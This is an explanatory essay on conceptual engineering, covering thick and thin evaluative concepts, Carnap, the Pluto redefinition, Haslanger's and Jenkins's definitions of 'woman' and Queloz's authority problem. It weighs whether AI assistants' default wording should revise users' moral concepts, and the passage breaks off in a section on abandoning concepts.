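# Conceptual engineering and whether AI assistants should revise their users' evaluative concepts

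## Evaluative concepts and the idea of improving them

Conceptual engineering is the practice of assessing the concepts people think with and trying to improve, replace, add or remove them. Philosophers have long done this under other names, but the field is young. The first volume devoted entirely to it, *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, edited by Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, appeared in 2020. A philosopher who proposes a better concept of truth or of gender can publish the proposal and hope that somebody adopts it. Companies that make AI assistants, by contrast, influence the wording that more than a billion people read, often on moral subjects, and the choice of one word over another can favour one concept over another. This raises the question of whether an assistant should ever try to revise its user's moral concepts.

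### Words, concepts and beliefs

A concept is, roughly, what a person uses to sort things and draw conclusions about them. A word expresses a concept and can come to express a different one. A belief is something a person takes to be true, and having one requires concepts. For example, nobody can believe that Venus is a planet without some concept of a planet.

The history of "planet" shows the difference between a word, a concept and a belief. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) recounts that for most of history planets were bright specks that moved differently from the stars, and that the word comes from the Greek for "wanderers". On that concept the Earth is not a planet, since nobody sees it wandering across the sky. After the invention of the telescope, astronomers used the same word for bodies that orbit the Sun, including the Earth. Many beliefs changed in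 the same period, but the change of concept was a further step. Someone could have accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun and still kept "planet" for the moving lights, disagreeing with the astronomers only about how to sort the heavenly bodies. Beliefs can also change while a concept stays the same, as when astronomers found Neptune in 1846 and learned that there was one more planet.

This distinction is not always so clear. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, and a few doubt that there are any. Some take a concept to be the body of information a person calls up by default when using a word. On that view, enough new beliefs amount to a new concept. The rough distinction is still adequate for most purposes.

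### Thin and thick concepts

An evaluative concept is one that people normally use to praise, blame or rank things. Philosophers call concepts such as good, bad, right and wrong thin because they have very little descriptive content. Thick concepts, such as cruel, brave, tactful and chaste, describe as well as evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses "selfish" to illustrate the difference. Calling an act bad condemns it but gives almost no idea of what happened. Calling it selfish normally condemns it too, but also implies that the agent put herself ahead of others to some significant degree.

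The label "thick concept" comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Williams characterised thick concepts as both guided by the world and action-guiding: the facts settle whether the concept applies, and if it does, someone often has a reason to act. This does not quite work as a definition, because anyone who thinks there are moral facts will reply that the facts also guide our use of "wrong". No rival definition has won general agreement, and some words are borderline ("honest" may be a plain description), but people have little trouble telling the clear cases apart.

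A thick concept can describe something and evaluate it at the same time. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who grants that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude, and calling it rude condemns it. So a moral conclusion seems to follow from an ordinary fact. The usual reply, which goes back to R. M. Hare, applies the same argument to a word whose morality one rejects. "This is an overt sexual display" would imply "this is lewd", which would imply "this is bad in a way". Many people accept the premise but refuse to condemn anything on that basis. They regard "lewd" as an objectionable concept, a thick concept whose built-in evaluation they think nobody should accept.

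Philosophers disagree about how a word conveys condemnation, and whether people who reject the condemnation can keep using the word depends on the answer. The condemnation may be part of the word's meaning, in which case they need another word or a new meaning for the old one. It may be a linguistic convention attached to the word that doesn't affect whether sentences containing it are true. Or speakers may only be in the habit of using the word to condemn, in which case they can keep the word and drop the condemnation, perhaps by using a flat tone or scare quotes.

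Thick concepts also tend to belong to particular ways of life. "Chaste" belongs to a certain kind of sexual morality and "noble" to a culture of honour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on thick concepts points out that a society may have a different concept of courage from ours or none at all. This makes thick concepts harder to revise than "planet", because a person who gives up the concept of chastity, for example, is probably giving up part of a morality with it.

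### From describing concepts to improving them

Conceptual analysis is older and more familiar than conceptual engineering. An analyst tries to describe a concept that people already have, usually by stating the conditions for something to fall under it. For example, a philosopher might propose conditions for knowledge and test them against cases. If the conditions exclude a case that people would call knowledge, the analyst counts that against the conditions. A conceptual engineer can accept the same mismatch, because the aim is to find a concept that works better than the one people have.

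The ancestor most philosophers name is Rudolf Carnap, the German-born logician who set out a method he called explication in 1950. To explicate is to replace a somewhat vague concept with a more exact one. The work has two stages. The first is to make clear, with examples and informal explanation, which use of the old concept is at issue: someone explicating "true" might want the sense in which a sentence is true and leave aside the sense in which a friend is. Then comes the replacement, which should meet four requirements, each a matter of degree:

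- Similarity. The new concept should be usable for most of what the old one was for. It need not cover exactly the same things. Carnap's example is the reclassification of whales, which the everyday concept of a fish had once included.
- Exactness. Carnap never fully defined this, but he was sympathetic to a suggestion by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, on which one expression is more precise than another if it admits some, but not all, of the other's possible interpretations, and no new ones.
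- Fruitfulness. The new concept should figure in many general statements, such as scientific laws or theorems.
- Simplicity, which counts only once the other three are satisfied.

Carnap's own work on confirmation shows what the method can achieve. He noticed that when scientists say evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they could mean two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* gives his definitions in terms of probability. E *absolutely* confirms H when the probability of H given E, written P(H | E), is above some fixed threshold. E *incrementally* confirms H when E makes H more probable than it was before, so that P(H | E) > P(H). Suppose a test result raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1% to 20%. The result confirms the diagnosis incrementally but, if the threshold is 90%, not absolutely. Carl Hempel had shown that several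 apparently obvious principles about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other, which is absurd. Carnap answered that some of the principles hold for absolute confirmation and others for incremental confirmation, and that the absurdity comes from confusing the two.

Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an ordinary concept with a more exact one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem about the original concept. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague and confused, so nothing of value is lost when a clearer language makes them vanish. This seems right for the puzzle about confirmation, but it is harder to believe about a woman who wonders whether a friend has been disloyal. The two friends had the vague, ordinary concept of loyalty in mind when they came to rely on each other, and an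 exact replacement might leave her question unanswered.

On Carnap's view, there is also no *correct* explication. One replacement can only be better than another for some purpose, which somebody has to choose.

### The case of "planet"

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* offers the 2006 definition of "planet" as a simple and largely unproblematic instance of Carnap's method. In 2005 astronomers had found Eris, an icy body beyond Pluto and about a quarter more massive. They had to either count Eris as a planet, perhaps with many others to follow, or reconsider Pluto's status. The following year, members of the International Astronomical Union voted to define a planet in our solar system as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit (IAU 2006). Pluto fails the last condition.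 The definition passed by so large a majority that nobody counted the votes, but the vote on a separate resolution making Pluto the prototype of a new class of objects was closer, at 237 to 157.

The IAU's definition of "planet" is respectable by Carnap's standards. It kept eight of the nine familiar planets and gave astronomers a written test to replace a list. But it is less exact than it looks. Clusters of asteroids lie along or near the orbits of both Earth and Jupiter, so some astronomers ask what it means for a planet to have "cleared" its orbit. The definition also covers only bodies that orbit the Sun, which excludes the roughly 6,000 planets known around other stars. The IAU adopted a separate working definition for those in 2018.

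Not everyone has accepted the result. The planetary scientist Paul Byrne told Cooper (2026), in *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status*, that Pluto and the other dwarf planets are all planets. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, recently told a congressional hearing that he too wants Pluto to be a planet again. According to Pearson (2026), in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't*, that could add more than a hundred new planets, possibly including our Moon. So a revision backed by a recognised authority, with no moral question at stake, is still disputed after twenty years. People also read an evaluation into it, as Cooper notes that much of the public took the official reclassification as a demotion.

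### What conceptual engineers do now

Conceptual engineers today have broader aims than Carnap, who mostly wanted better tools for science and philosophy. In their introduction to the 2020 volume, Cappelen and Plunkett give Cappelen's definition of conceptual engineering as assessing our "representational devices" (a deliberately loose term that covers both words and concepts), working out how to improve them, and trying to put the improvements into effect. Plunkett prefers the term "conceptual ethics" for the study of which concepts we should use and why, which someone can pursue without wanting to change how anybody talks. Contributors to the volume use this terminology in conflicting ways.

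Conceptual engineers look for several kinds of defect. A concept might be incoherent, get in the way of good reasoning, hold back a science, or do moral or political harm. The last kind concerns Sally Haslanger, whose proposals about gender and race are among the best-known in the field. Burgess and colleagues' volume lists four responses to a defective concept: living with the defect, abandoning the concept, improving it, or replacing it for certain purposes. Getting others to go along with a change is difficult, and Cappelen himself doubts that people have much control over this.

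### AI assistants and their users

A large language model is a neural network that a company trains on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The company then trains it further, with examples and ratings of good answers, until it can hold a conversation and follow instructions. An assistant is a conversational product that runs on such a model. The company that trains the model, called the developer, sets the assistant's default behaviour, including its default wording, which is the wording it uses when the user has not asked for particular words. A developer may set rules for a few sensitive terms, but most of the wording results from training. Someone who asks for help with a eulogy or a complaint gets dozens of these word choices at once and may not notice any of them.

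AI assistants have a very large number of users. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief from 3 December 2026, reports OpenAI's figures of more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, up from 900 million in February, with over 100 million of them paying. Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) specifies that these are monthly users. These are the companies' own counts, and they shouldn't be added together because they cover different periods and many people use both products.

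### Three illustrative cases

The following cases are invented, as illustrations of what an assistant may face.

**Case A.** A father asks an assistant to help him write a letter to his adult daughter. He and his community call her conduct "unchaste". He uses the word in his request and expects it in the letter.

**Case B.** Two people each ask an assistant to summarise the same dispute over whether their state should issue driving licences to people without legal permission to live in the country. (That description is also a choice of words.) One writes "illegal alien" and the other "undocumented immigrant".

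**Case C.** A woman's manager keeps making remarks about her looks, although she has told him she does not want them. She calls it "flirting" and asks for a reply that will stop it without making work unpleasant. She does not mention sexual harassment or ask whether the term fits.

In case A, the word expresses a thick concept shared by a community, and the father knows what it means. Someone who objects to the word will object to the condemnation built into it. The person the father is condemning is not part of the conversation.

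Case B involves two competing charged expressions for much the same people. One draws attention to a breach of the law and the other to missing papers, and readers will tend to draw different conclusions from each. The assistant has to call these people something in its summary. If it uses one expression for both users, one of them gets the other side's term. If it copies each user's own expression, the two users get differently loaded accounts of the same dispute.

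In case C, there may be nothing wrong with the woman's concept of flirting, but it may not fit what her manager is doing, and harassment, a concept she has not applied, may fit better. The difference matters in practice because someone who thinks of the remarks as harassment may conclude that she has grounds for a formal complaint. It is unclear from her message whether she has never thought of them that way, has considered the term and decided it is wrong, or is avoiding it because of what would follow.

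## What makes a revised concept better

The astronomers who redefined "planet" broadly agreed that the word should sort the bodies they study in a useful way. Moral and political concepts are harder to improve because people want different things from them. Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, developed the best-known method for improving them, which she calls ameliorative analysis. She used it to propose a new concept of woman, which philosophers still debate.

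### Ameliorative analysis

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, points out that a question like "What is knowledge?" can mean several things. A person who asks it may want an account of the concept we already have, and can get one by reflecting on cases. Another may want to know what people have been referring to with the word "know", which takes empirical research. Haslanger's method is to ask why we need a concept of knowledge at all and which concept would best meet that need.

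The first step is to ask what the concept is for. Haslanger argues that a concept must do more than help us state truths, because truths are too easy to find. Anyone can list hundreds of them about the furniture in a room. An inquiry has to select the truths that matter, and which ones matter depends on its purpose. That purpose must also be legitimate, since a concept could be very good at serving a purpose that nobody ought to pursue.

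The next step is to compare the concept people think they use with the one they really use. Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, calls these the manifest concept and the operative concept, and gives an example from her son's school. The rule was that a pupil who arrived after the 8:25 bell was "tardy", but on Wednesdays his teacher handed in the attendance sheet only after the first period and marked everyone who had arrived by then as present. The manifest concept of tardiness was therefore arriving after the bell, while the operative concept in that classroom on a Wednesday was arriving after the sheet had gone in. Her son understood this and told her not to worry about running late.

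The final step is to propose a target concept, the one people should be using given their legitimate purposes. For tardiness, someone would have to ask why a school records lateness and which definition would serve that purpose. They can't learn this from the rule or the practice. Haslanger makes the same point with an MIT rule that students may take an "incomplete" in a course only if they have handed in 80% of the work. Suppose many lecturers grant incompletes for less, each assuming that colleagues keep to the rule. A strict lecturer will call the extra incompletes mistakes, and a lenient one will say that the practice shows what an incomplete is. They can agree on everything that has happened and still disagree, because they are arguing about what the policy ought to be.

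Haslanger sets two conditions for using an ordinary word to name a target concept. The word should keep its central functions, for instance by helping to explain much the same phenomena as before. Using it this way should also be politically acceptable, which depends on the goals behind the change and on its effects, including unintended ones. She admits that she cannot state the second condition in general terms.

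Haslanger's later paper *How Not to Change the Subject* (2020) distinguishes epistemic from semantic amelioration. Epistemic amelioration is, roughly, coming to understand a concept better without changing what it covers. For example, people who think all evergreens have needles improve their understanding of the concept when they learn that holly is an evergreen. Semantic amelioration changes the concept's content. Haslanger argues that this is coherent and sometimes worthwhile when the new content would serve the concept's function better. Semantic amelioration is more controversial and matters more here.

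### Haslanger's definition of "woman"

Haslanger wanted concepts of gender and race that would be effective tools against injustice. They had to help explain lasting inequalities between males and females while allowing for large differences among women of different races and classes. Many feminists doubted that any definition of "woman" could do this, because females of all times and places seem to have nothing social in common, and any definition risks treating some women as more real than others.

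Her solution was to define a woman by her social position and keep the word "female" for the body. In Haslanger's fullest version, S is a woman if and only if three things are true:

1. People regularly observe or imagine S to have bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.
2. According to the dominant ideology of S's society, these features mark S out for certain social positions, and those positions are in fact subordinate.
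3. Meeting the first two conditions plays a part in S's systematic subordination along at least one dimension, such as the economic, political or legal.

The phrase "observe or imagine" makes the definition depend on perceived rather than actual anatomy, so someone without a female body could be a woman, and a female who always passes as a man would not be. "In fact subordinate" lets the definition apply even in societies that regard the position of women as natural or honoured. Because subordination in one dimension is enough, a rich woman with great privileges can still count. The definition of a man is parallel, with privilege in place of subordination.

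Haslanger adds a version of her definitions for particular contexts, so someone may be a woman overall without functioning as one in every setting. She argues that Black men in the United States benefit from being male in some settings but are not socially positioned as men in others, such as those where the police may single them out for violence as Black males.

Critics object that some women are not oppressed, and offer Queen Elizabeth II as an example. Haslanger doubts that there are many such cases but allows that there could be. She says they are not counterexamples, because she meant to pick out a group that matters for feminist politics. She even hopes for a day when there are no more women, though there would still be females. This sounds absurd on the ordinary concept of a woman, but it makes sense on hers because she defines women as oppressed.

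The definition also makes it true by stipulation that women are subordinated, but this doesn't settle any factual dispute. A sceptic who denies that society subordinates females can accept the definition and conclude that there are no women in Haslanger's sense. Evidence about wages, laws and violence is therefore as relevant as before, and the definition makes it central to the concept.

Haslanger chose the familiar term, though coining a new one would have been easier, because people care about being women or men, and she wanted them to see these identities as products of injustice and to refuse them. But she wrote that she would use a different word if someone else was determined to have this one. She also expected that we would need several concepts of gender for different purposes, which seems right. For example, a doctor deciding whom to screen for cervical cancer would have little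 use for hers.

### Jenkins's objection

In *Amelioration and Inclusion*, Jenkins (2016) accepts ameliorative analysis but argues that Haslanger's definition wrongly excludes many trans women. Jenkins considers four situations a trans woman might be in and asks whether Haslanger's definition would count her as functioning as a woman in each.

| The trans woman's situation | Functioning as a woman? |
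|---|---|
| She does not present as a woman, and people take her for a man | No |
| She presents as a woman, but people see a man pretending | No, even if they mistreat her for it |
| People accept her as a woman because they believe she has female bodily features | Yes, if this belief contributes to her subordination |
| People accept her as a woman because she presents as one, whatever they believe about her body | No, even if they subordinate her as a woman |

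For Haslanger, being a woman means functioning as one most of the time, so only trans women who are usually in the third situation qualify. She could justify leaving out females who are not oppressed by arguing that feminism is not mainly about them, but that argument does not apply to trans women, who suffer a great deal of oppression, much of it tied to other people's refusal to accept their gender.

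Jenkins considers how a defender of Haslanger might reply. They might say that the definition describes an unjust system without endorsing it, so being left out of a subordinate class is no insult, and that trans women could still be women in some other sense, such as having the gender identity of a woman. Jenkins answers that Haslanger makes social position the core of gender and everything else secondary. Trans women would then be women only in a secondary sense, and a movement organised around the core concept would marginalise them.

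Another reply is to change the first condition so that people must imagine that S has a female gender identity rather than a female body. This fails for the woman in the first row of the table, because nobody around her imagines that she has one. Jenkins concludes that any definition based on how others treat a person will leave out some trans women.

Jenkins thinks the problem comes from Haslanger's goals rather than from the ameliorative method itself. An ameliorative inquiry can only be as good as its goals, and people set those goals with some idea of who "we" are. One of Haslanger's goals was to take women's agency seriously. Jenkins argues that if the inquirers include trans women from the start, this goal already requires respecting how trans women identify.

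Jenkins therefore proposes two concepts of equal standing. Being *classed as a woman* is close to Haslanger's definition. *Having a female gender identity* means having an internal "map" that guides a person through the social and material life of people classed as women. Someone with this map need not obey the norms of that life. One woman removes her leg hair because it feels wrong to her, and another happily leaves it, but both take the norm that women's legs should be hairless to apply to them. A man with equally hairy legs does not take it to apply to him. For practical reasons, Jenkins would reserve the word "woman" for people with this identity and use a longer phrase for people classed as women.

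The idea came partly from her time on a committee organising a women-only march against violence against women. The members wanted to include all trans women, and also people who did not call themselves women but faced attacks or harassment as women. No single concept covered both groups. They finally invited all "self-defining women" and anyone who suffered discrimination because others perceived them as female. This is good evidence that two concepts can be useful where one is not, at least to people who share the committee's aims.

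Jenkins openly assumes, without defending it, that trans women are women and trans men are men. Readers who reject this premise will not see the exclusion as a defect. Kirkland (2019), who accepts it, objects in *Feminist Aims and a Trans-Inclusive Definition of "Woman"* that Jenkins never explains why the exclusion contradicts feminist aims. Haslanger no longer fully stands by her definition, partly because it marginalises trans women.

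Jenkins's concept of identity has gaps too. She imagines a person who thinks of herself as a woman but whose idea of femininity, such as always wearing green socks, has no connection with any society's norms. On Jenkins's account, this person has no female gender identity. Such people must be very rare, but others have argued that every definition so far leaves out somebody who identifies as a woman or includes somebody who does not. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini proposes a single theory in which gender identity determines a person's gender, and social position determines it for people who have no gender identity.

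### Better for what purpose?

Haslanger and Jenkins are both feminists, accept the same method, and agree about most of the facts. They still reach different concepts because they begin with different ideas of what feminism needs. In a footnote to her 2005 paper, Haslanger accepts the general point that whether a new concept is an improvement depends on the purposes of the inquiry.

A concept can still serve a given purpose well or badly, and people can often find out which by trying it, as Jenkins's committee did. People can also criticise the purpose, but the method cannot settle disagreements about which purposes are legitimate. For example, a conservative religious community could carry out its own ameliorative analysis of chastity. Its members might decide that the concept is for protecting marriage and honouring God, notice that in practice they apply it mostly to daughters, and propose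 a target concept that binds sons just as strictly. This would follow Haslanger's steps. Many feminists would think the community should abandon the concept instead, and they would have to argue for that on moral grounds.

### Must a better concept preserve knowledge?

The epistemologist Mona Simion has proposed a standard that does not depend on anyone's politics. According to *Ideology and normativity* (Podosky, 2018), she holds that revising a concept should not cause epistemic loss, which is roughly a loss of knowledge. Suppose a clinic stopped distinguishing type 1 from type 2 diabetes because patients with type 2 felt that the label blamed them. Simion's rule would forbid this change, despite its kind motive, because staff would find it harder to keep track of who needs insulin to survive.

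The rule is attractive for a widely used AI assistant because people with opposed politics can all want to avoid becoming more ignorant. Haslanger's definition may even satisfy it, since it keeps "female" as a separate term and people could still say everything they used to say about bodies. Much would depend on how carefully they kept "woman" and "female" apart.

Podosky objects that thought can change the world it describes, so it is sometimes worth deliberately accepting a loss when revising a concept. His amendment permits the loss when using the new concept can change the world so that the concept becomes accurate. Suppose a school calls pupils "mathematical" only if they already do well in tests. A new head wants teachers to apply the word to any pupil who could learn advanced mathematics with good teaching, and to treat almost everyone as mathematical from the first day. Teachers'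 judgements will get worse at first, because they will expect some pupils to succeed who are nowhere near ready. But the judgements may come true if the change leads teachers to teach those pupils properly.

Podosky has a point, but his condition is not enough, because using a concept can also make it accurate in harmful ways. If teachers class a group of children as unteachable and stop teaching them, the children will learn less and the classification will look more accurate every year. So a concept's capacity to become true through use cannot be what makes it good. Someone still has to judge whether the changes it would cause are improvements, which brings back the disagreement about purposes.

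Simion has since written a book about the whole field with Christoph Kelp, *Knowledge and Conceptual Engineering* (2026). They base their account on the functions of concepts and ask when conceptual engineering is morally and when it is epistemically permissible. Both questions are necessary. The clinic's revision goes wrong because of what the staff no longer know, while classifying children as unteachable could be accurate and still do them great harm.

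### Telling improvement from its opposite

The philosopher Teresa Marques asks how we can tell whether revising a concept improves it or makes it worse. Good intentions are not enough, as the diabetes example suggests, and neither is making the concept tidier.

A debate about liberty shows how a well-meant revision might make a concept worse. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, describes how the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to define liberty as an equally distributed right, so that liberty and equality could never conflict. Bernard Williams replied that people care about liberty largely because they do not want to be in someone else's power, and that a new definition would not change that. A landowner who has to give up a field for a public reservoir has lost some liberty and can reasonably resent it, even if the decision is just.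 On Dworkin's definition, the owner would be wrong to call this a loss of liberty.

If Williams is right, this is what Queloz calls "deteriorative engineering", because it hides a real conflict between things people want. This suggests that a useful test of a revision is whether it stops people from noticing something that matters to them. A revision can fail this test even if its author means well and the revised concept is consistent. The test won't settle every case, though, since Dworkin would presumably say that the owner has lost a field but no liberty worth protecting.

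### Why should anyone accept the new concept?

Even if a philosopher has found a concept that is better for some good purpose, the people who are supposed to use it may still ask why they should. Queloz calls this the authority problem. It concerns living by a concept, which means treating what it picks out as a reason to do things, and this takes more than understanding the concept. Anyone can learn what the Sabbath is and what observing it involves without ever keeping it.

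Conceptual engineers often defend a revised concept as more precise or more consistent. That may be enough in logic, because logicians want precision and consistency. Kevin Scharp, for instance, has proposed replacing the concept of truth with two concepts that avoid certain paradoxes, and logicians working on those paradoxes have a reason to be interested. Outside logic, precision is a weak argument for revising a concept. Queloz borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a person who asks for a bread knife and will not be grateful for a razor blade just because it is sharper.

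The concept of a person is a more serious example. It is vague in ordinary use, and people argue about how it bears on abortion. Michael Tooley and others have tried to make it exact. But if the exact concept implied that killing a newborn baby is sometimes permissible, most people would rather keep the vague one. It is hard to see why they shouldn't, since they never cared that much about having an exact concept of a person.

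Queloz uses the authority problem to reinterpret Strawson's complaint that Carnap's method changes the subject. Conceptual engineers usually answer that they haven't changed the subject if the new concept has the same function as the old one. Queloz thinks people care about staying on the subject mainly because they want the new concept to serve the concerns that led them to use the old one. On this view, the woman who wonders whether her friend has been disloyal can reject an exact definition of loyalty if it doesn't help her decide whether to trust the friend again.

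On Simion's account, as Queloz presents it, a concept's function is to produce the beneficial effects that help explain why people still have it. Knowing a concept's function in this sense tells us how we came to have the concept, but not why we should want it now. For example, a concept may have lasted because it helped men control women, which gives women no reason to keep it.

Queloz therefore starts from people's present concerns, meaning their needs, interests, projects and ideals. The conceptual engineer should be able to show someone that living by a concept would satisfy one of their concerns better than doing without it, which gives them some reason to adopt it. The person must still endorse the concern after reflection, which excludes concerns that rest on deception. The concern can be a moral one, such as fairness, so the argument need not appeal to self-interest.

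A reason of this kind can be outweighed. Queloz discusses a gay man in a violently homophobic society, whose safety depends on passing as a "real man". He has a reason to pay attention to that concept, but the concept frustrates much else he cares about, including being honest about who he is. He might let it guide his behaviour in dangerous company and reject it everywhere else.

The same concept can therefore have authority for some people and none for others. Queloz doesn't regard this as a troubling sort of relativism, because whether a concept serves a given person's concerns is still a matter of fact, and people can still criticise concepts they think are biased or unjust. But it does mean that a reformer cannot show that other people should adopt a concept just by showing how well it serves the reformer's own aims. Haslanger quotes the writer Trey Ellis on a newspaper editorial that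 supported replacing "Black" with "African-American". Ellis objected to taking a new name for himself from people who had settled on it at a cocktail party to which he "wasn't even invited".

A developer that wanted its assistant to favour a revised moral concept would have to answer the authority problem for each user, and users have very different concerns. In case C, where the woman calls her manager's remarks "flirting", the developer may have a good answer. She wants the remarks to stop, and the concept of harassment could help by connecting them with rules and complaint procedures that she can use. That gives her a reason of her own to adopt the concept, even if her wish to keep work pleasant outweighs it. Case A is much harder, because the father who calls his daughter "unchaste" wants to tell her something in terms that his community recognises. The developer could not solve the authority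 problem for him by claiming that its own concept of sexual conduct is fairer or more exact. The assistant might appeal to something else he probably cares about, such as staying on speaking terms with his daughter, but that would only give him a reason to choose a different word for the letter, and not much reason to stop thinking of her as unchaste.

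## When an evaluative concept is objectionable, and the remedies

In case A, a father calls his daughter "unchaste". A critic could object that sex outside marriage is not wrong, that the father is drawing unfair conclusions from it, or that he is ignoring something more important about how his daughter lives. A remedy for one of these faults may not fix the others.

### What can be wrong with a thick concept

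The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen is mainly interested in unjustified evaluations, such as the one critics object to in "lewd". In *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials* (2009), he counts a concept as objectionable if the features it picks out do not make anything good or bad in the way the concept implies.

People can dislike a word without objecting to the concept in this way. Many people would call a puppy "cute" but not a grown woman, yet they have nothing against the concept itself. An atheist may reject "sinful" because it implies that there is a God to sin against, and still condemn most of what believers call sins.

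Almost any thick concept could have critics of the kind Väyrynen describes. Some religious fundamentalists object to the approval that usually comes with "tolerant", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the laissez-faire capitalist who sees nothing bad about selfishness. So the fact that somebody objects to a concept is little evidence that it is objectionable. Whether "lewd" is objectionable depends on whether sexual display is bad, which nobody can find out by studying the word.

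A concept may also lead people to harmful conclusions. Until the 1970s, American courts commonly allowed a man on trial for rape to present evidence that the woman was "unchaste". Courts reasoned that a woman who had agreed to sex outside marriage before had probably agreed this time too, and some judges also thought her less likely to tell the truth. Neither conclusion follows, even if chastity is a virtue.

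"Lewd" also shows how a concept can draw attention away from what matters. Most people would call a man lewd if he exposed himself to strangers on a train, and some would say the same of a couple dancing suggestively at a private party. The most important difference is that the strangers on the train did not consent, and the word doesn't mark that difference. *Epistemic Injustice at the Conceptual Level* (O'Madagain 2019) holds that a good concept groups things that are similar enough for us to learn about one from another. Someone who sees a bluebird lay a blue egg can reasonably infer that other bluebirds do the same, but not that every bird in the garden does, because those birds are too different from each other. Likewise, it would be rash to draw conclusions about the couple at the party from the harm done on the train. O'Madagain adds that concepts should also cover a good number of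 cases, since a generalisation about a single bird is of little use, so finer distinctions are not always better.

### Is the condemnation part of the meaning?

The traditional view, often associated with Bernard Williams, is that a thick word's evaluation is part of its meaning. Bedke (2014), reviewing *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*, illustrates this by praising its author for "deftly" handling the evidence. "Deftly" would be inaccurate if the handling had been clumsy, and someone who uses the word isn't neutral about the quality of the work. On the usual version of this view, "the dance was lewd" is true only if the dance was bad in some way.

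Philosophers often test the view with sentences such as "Tom is cruel, but he is not bad". If the sentence isn't contradictory, badness isn't part of what "cruel" means. Philosophers have tended to rely on their own sense of what sounds contradictory. According to a contribution to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, nobody had studied thick concepts systematically with ordinary speakers.

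Väyrynen's evidence comes from how people disagree. Suppose the Pope calls an unmarried couple, Brad and Janet, chaste. Someone who replies that they aren't chaste because they often have sex disagrees with him about what Brad and Janet do. A stricter Catholic who replies that they abstain but really want to have sex disagrees with him about what chastity requires. A person who objects to the whole concept disagrees in a third way. She thinks that being chaste would not make the couple any better, so she does not care how much restraint they must show to count as chaste.

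On the traditional view, "chaste" means, in part, that something is good in a certain way, so if she thinks that nothing is good in that way, she should be willing to say that Brad and Janet are not chaste. Väyrynen expects that most critics would be unwilling to say this, and he takes their reluctance as strong evidence that the evaluation is not, in general, part of what thick words mean. In a later book, *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*, he argues that general norms of conversation explain the reluctance better. Roughly, listeners know that people who call others chaste nearly always approve of chastity, so they assume that this speaker does too.

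The evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because people have many reasons for not saying what they believe to be true. A defender of the traditional view could reply that "they aren't chaste" is true when the critic says it but misleading, because everyone would take it as gossip about Brad and Janet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about refusing to call something lewd. A dried plum is still a prune even if someone refuses to call it one.

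### The critic's difficulty

Whichever account is right, the critic has a practical problem. Suppose the father in case A asks a friend whether his daughter is unchaste. If the friend says yes, he seems to join in the condemnation. If he says no, he seems to vouch for her by the same standard, as if breaking it would have been serious. Väyrynen compares this with racial slurs, where denying that a slur applies to someone is usually about as unacceptable as applying it.

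The friend cannot avoid this just by privately withholding the condemnation. Väyrynen points out that thick words usually convey their evaluations whatever the speaker intends. This matters for his own account as well as the traditional one. If the condemnation comes from how people generally use the word, a community might remove it by using the word differently, but one speaker can't do so by deciding to mean something neutral.

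Oscar Wilde faced this difficulty in court in 1895. Edward Carson, the opposing barrister, asked him several times whether he thought a short story was blasphemous. Wilde called it disgusting and horrible and said its ending was wrong, before finally answering that "blasphemous" was "not a word of mine". He was refusing to judge the story by that standard, and he had to do so explicitly because neither "yes" nor "no" would have expressed the refusal. It also made him sound evasive, which is a risk for anyone who answers this way. The father's friend could similarly describe the standard without applying it, by saying that the daughter has broken the community's rule and that he doesn't share the rule.

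### Keeping, revising and replacing

The least disruptive remedy is to keep the concept and argue about how people apply it. For example, people sometimes call a woman selfish for not wanting children. If she replies that her decision leaves nobody worse off, she is accepting that selfishness is bad and denying that she is selfish. This remedy is often enough when the evaluation is sound and people misapply the concept. It would not help the daughter in case A if she thinks the standard itself is wrong.

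Revising means keeping the word and changing the concept it expresses. Cappelen (2023), in *The Concept of Democracy*, gives "marriage" and "family" as examples. Many countries now include same-sex couples in marriage. Some had already offered them civil partnerships with most of the same rights, but many couples still wanted marriage, partly because calling a relationship a marriage honours it. They could get that honour only if the word "marriage" came to cover them.

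Carrying an old evaluation over to new cases is more contentious when the evaluation is negative. O'Madagain considers the idea that racism includes positive generalisations about a disadvantaged minority as well as negative ones. Most people already believe racism is bad, so anyone who accepts the wider concept has to condemn remarks that may have seemed like compliments. Condemning them may well be right, since such remarks can do harm, but it is a new moral judgement, and the people who have to make it can reasonably ask for an argument.

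Replacing means bringing in a new word, and ideally a better concept, to do much the same job. Psychologists used to write about "mental retardation" and now write about intellectual disability. One of the main journals in the field, the *American Journal on Mental Retardation*, changed its name to match. Researchers and doctors could not simply drop the old term, because they still needed a way to identify people who might need support, but they hoped to leave behind the contempt attached to it. "Idiot" was once a technical term too, and it became an insult because people went on despising those it described. A new word can become an insult in the same way if the attitude behind the old concept survives.

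### Abandoning: the case of "democracy"

Sometimes people stop using a concept and put nothing in its place. Astronomers lost interest in "Vulcan" after they learned there was no such planet near Mercury, and many atheists rarely use "sin" or "blasphemy". In 1970 the anthropologist Aidan Southall argued against the concept of a tribe. Anthropologists usually took a tribe to be, among other things, a politically independent society, but by then states claimed every inhabited part of the earth.

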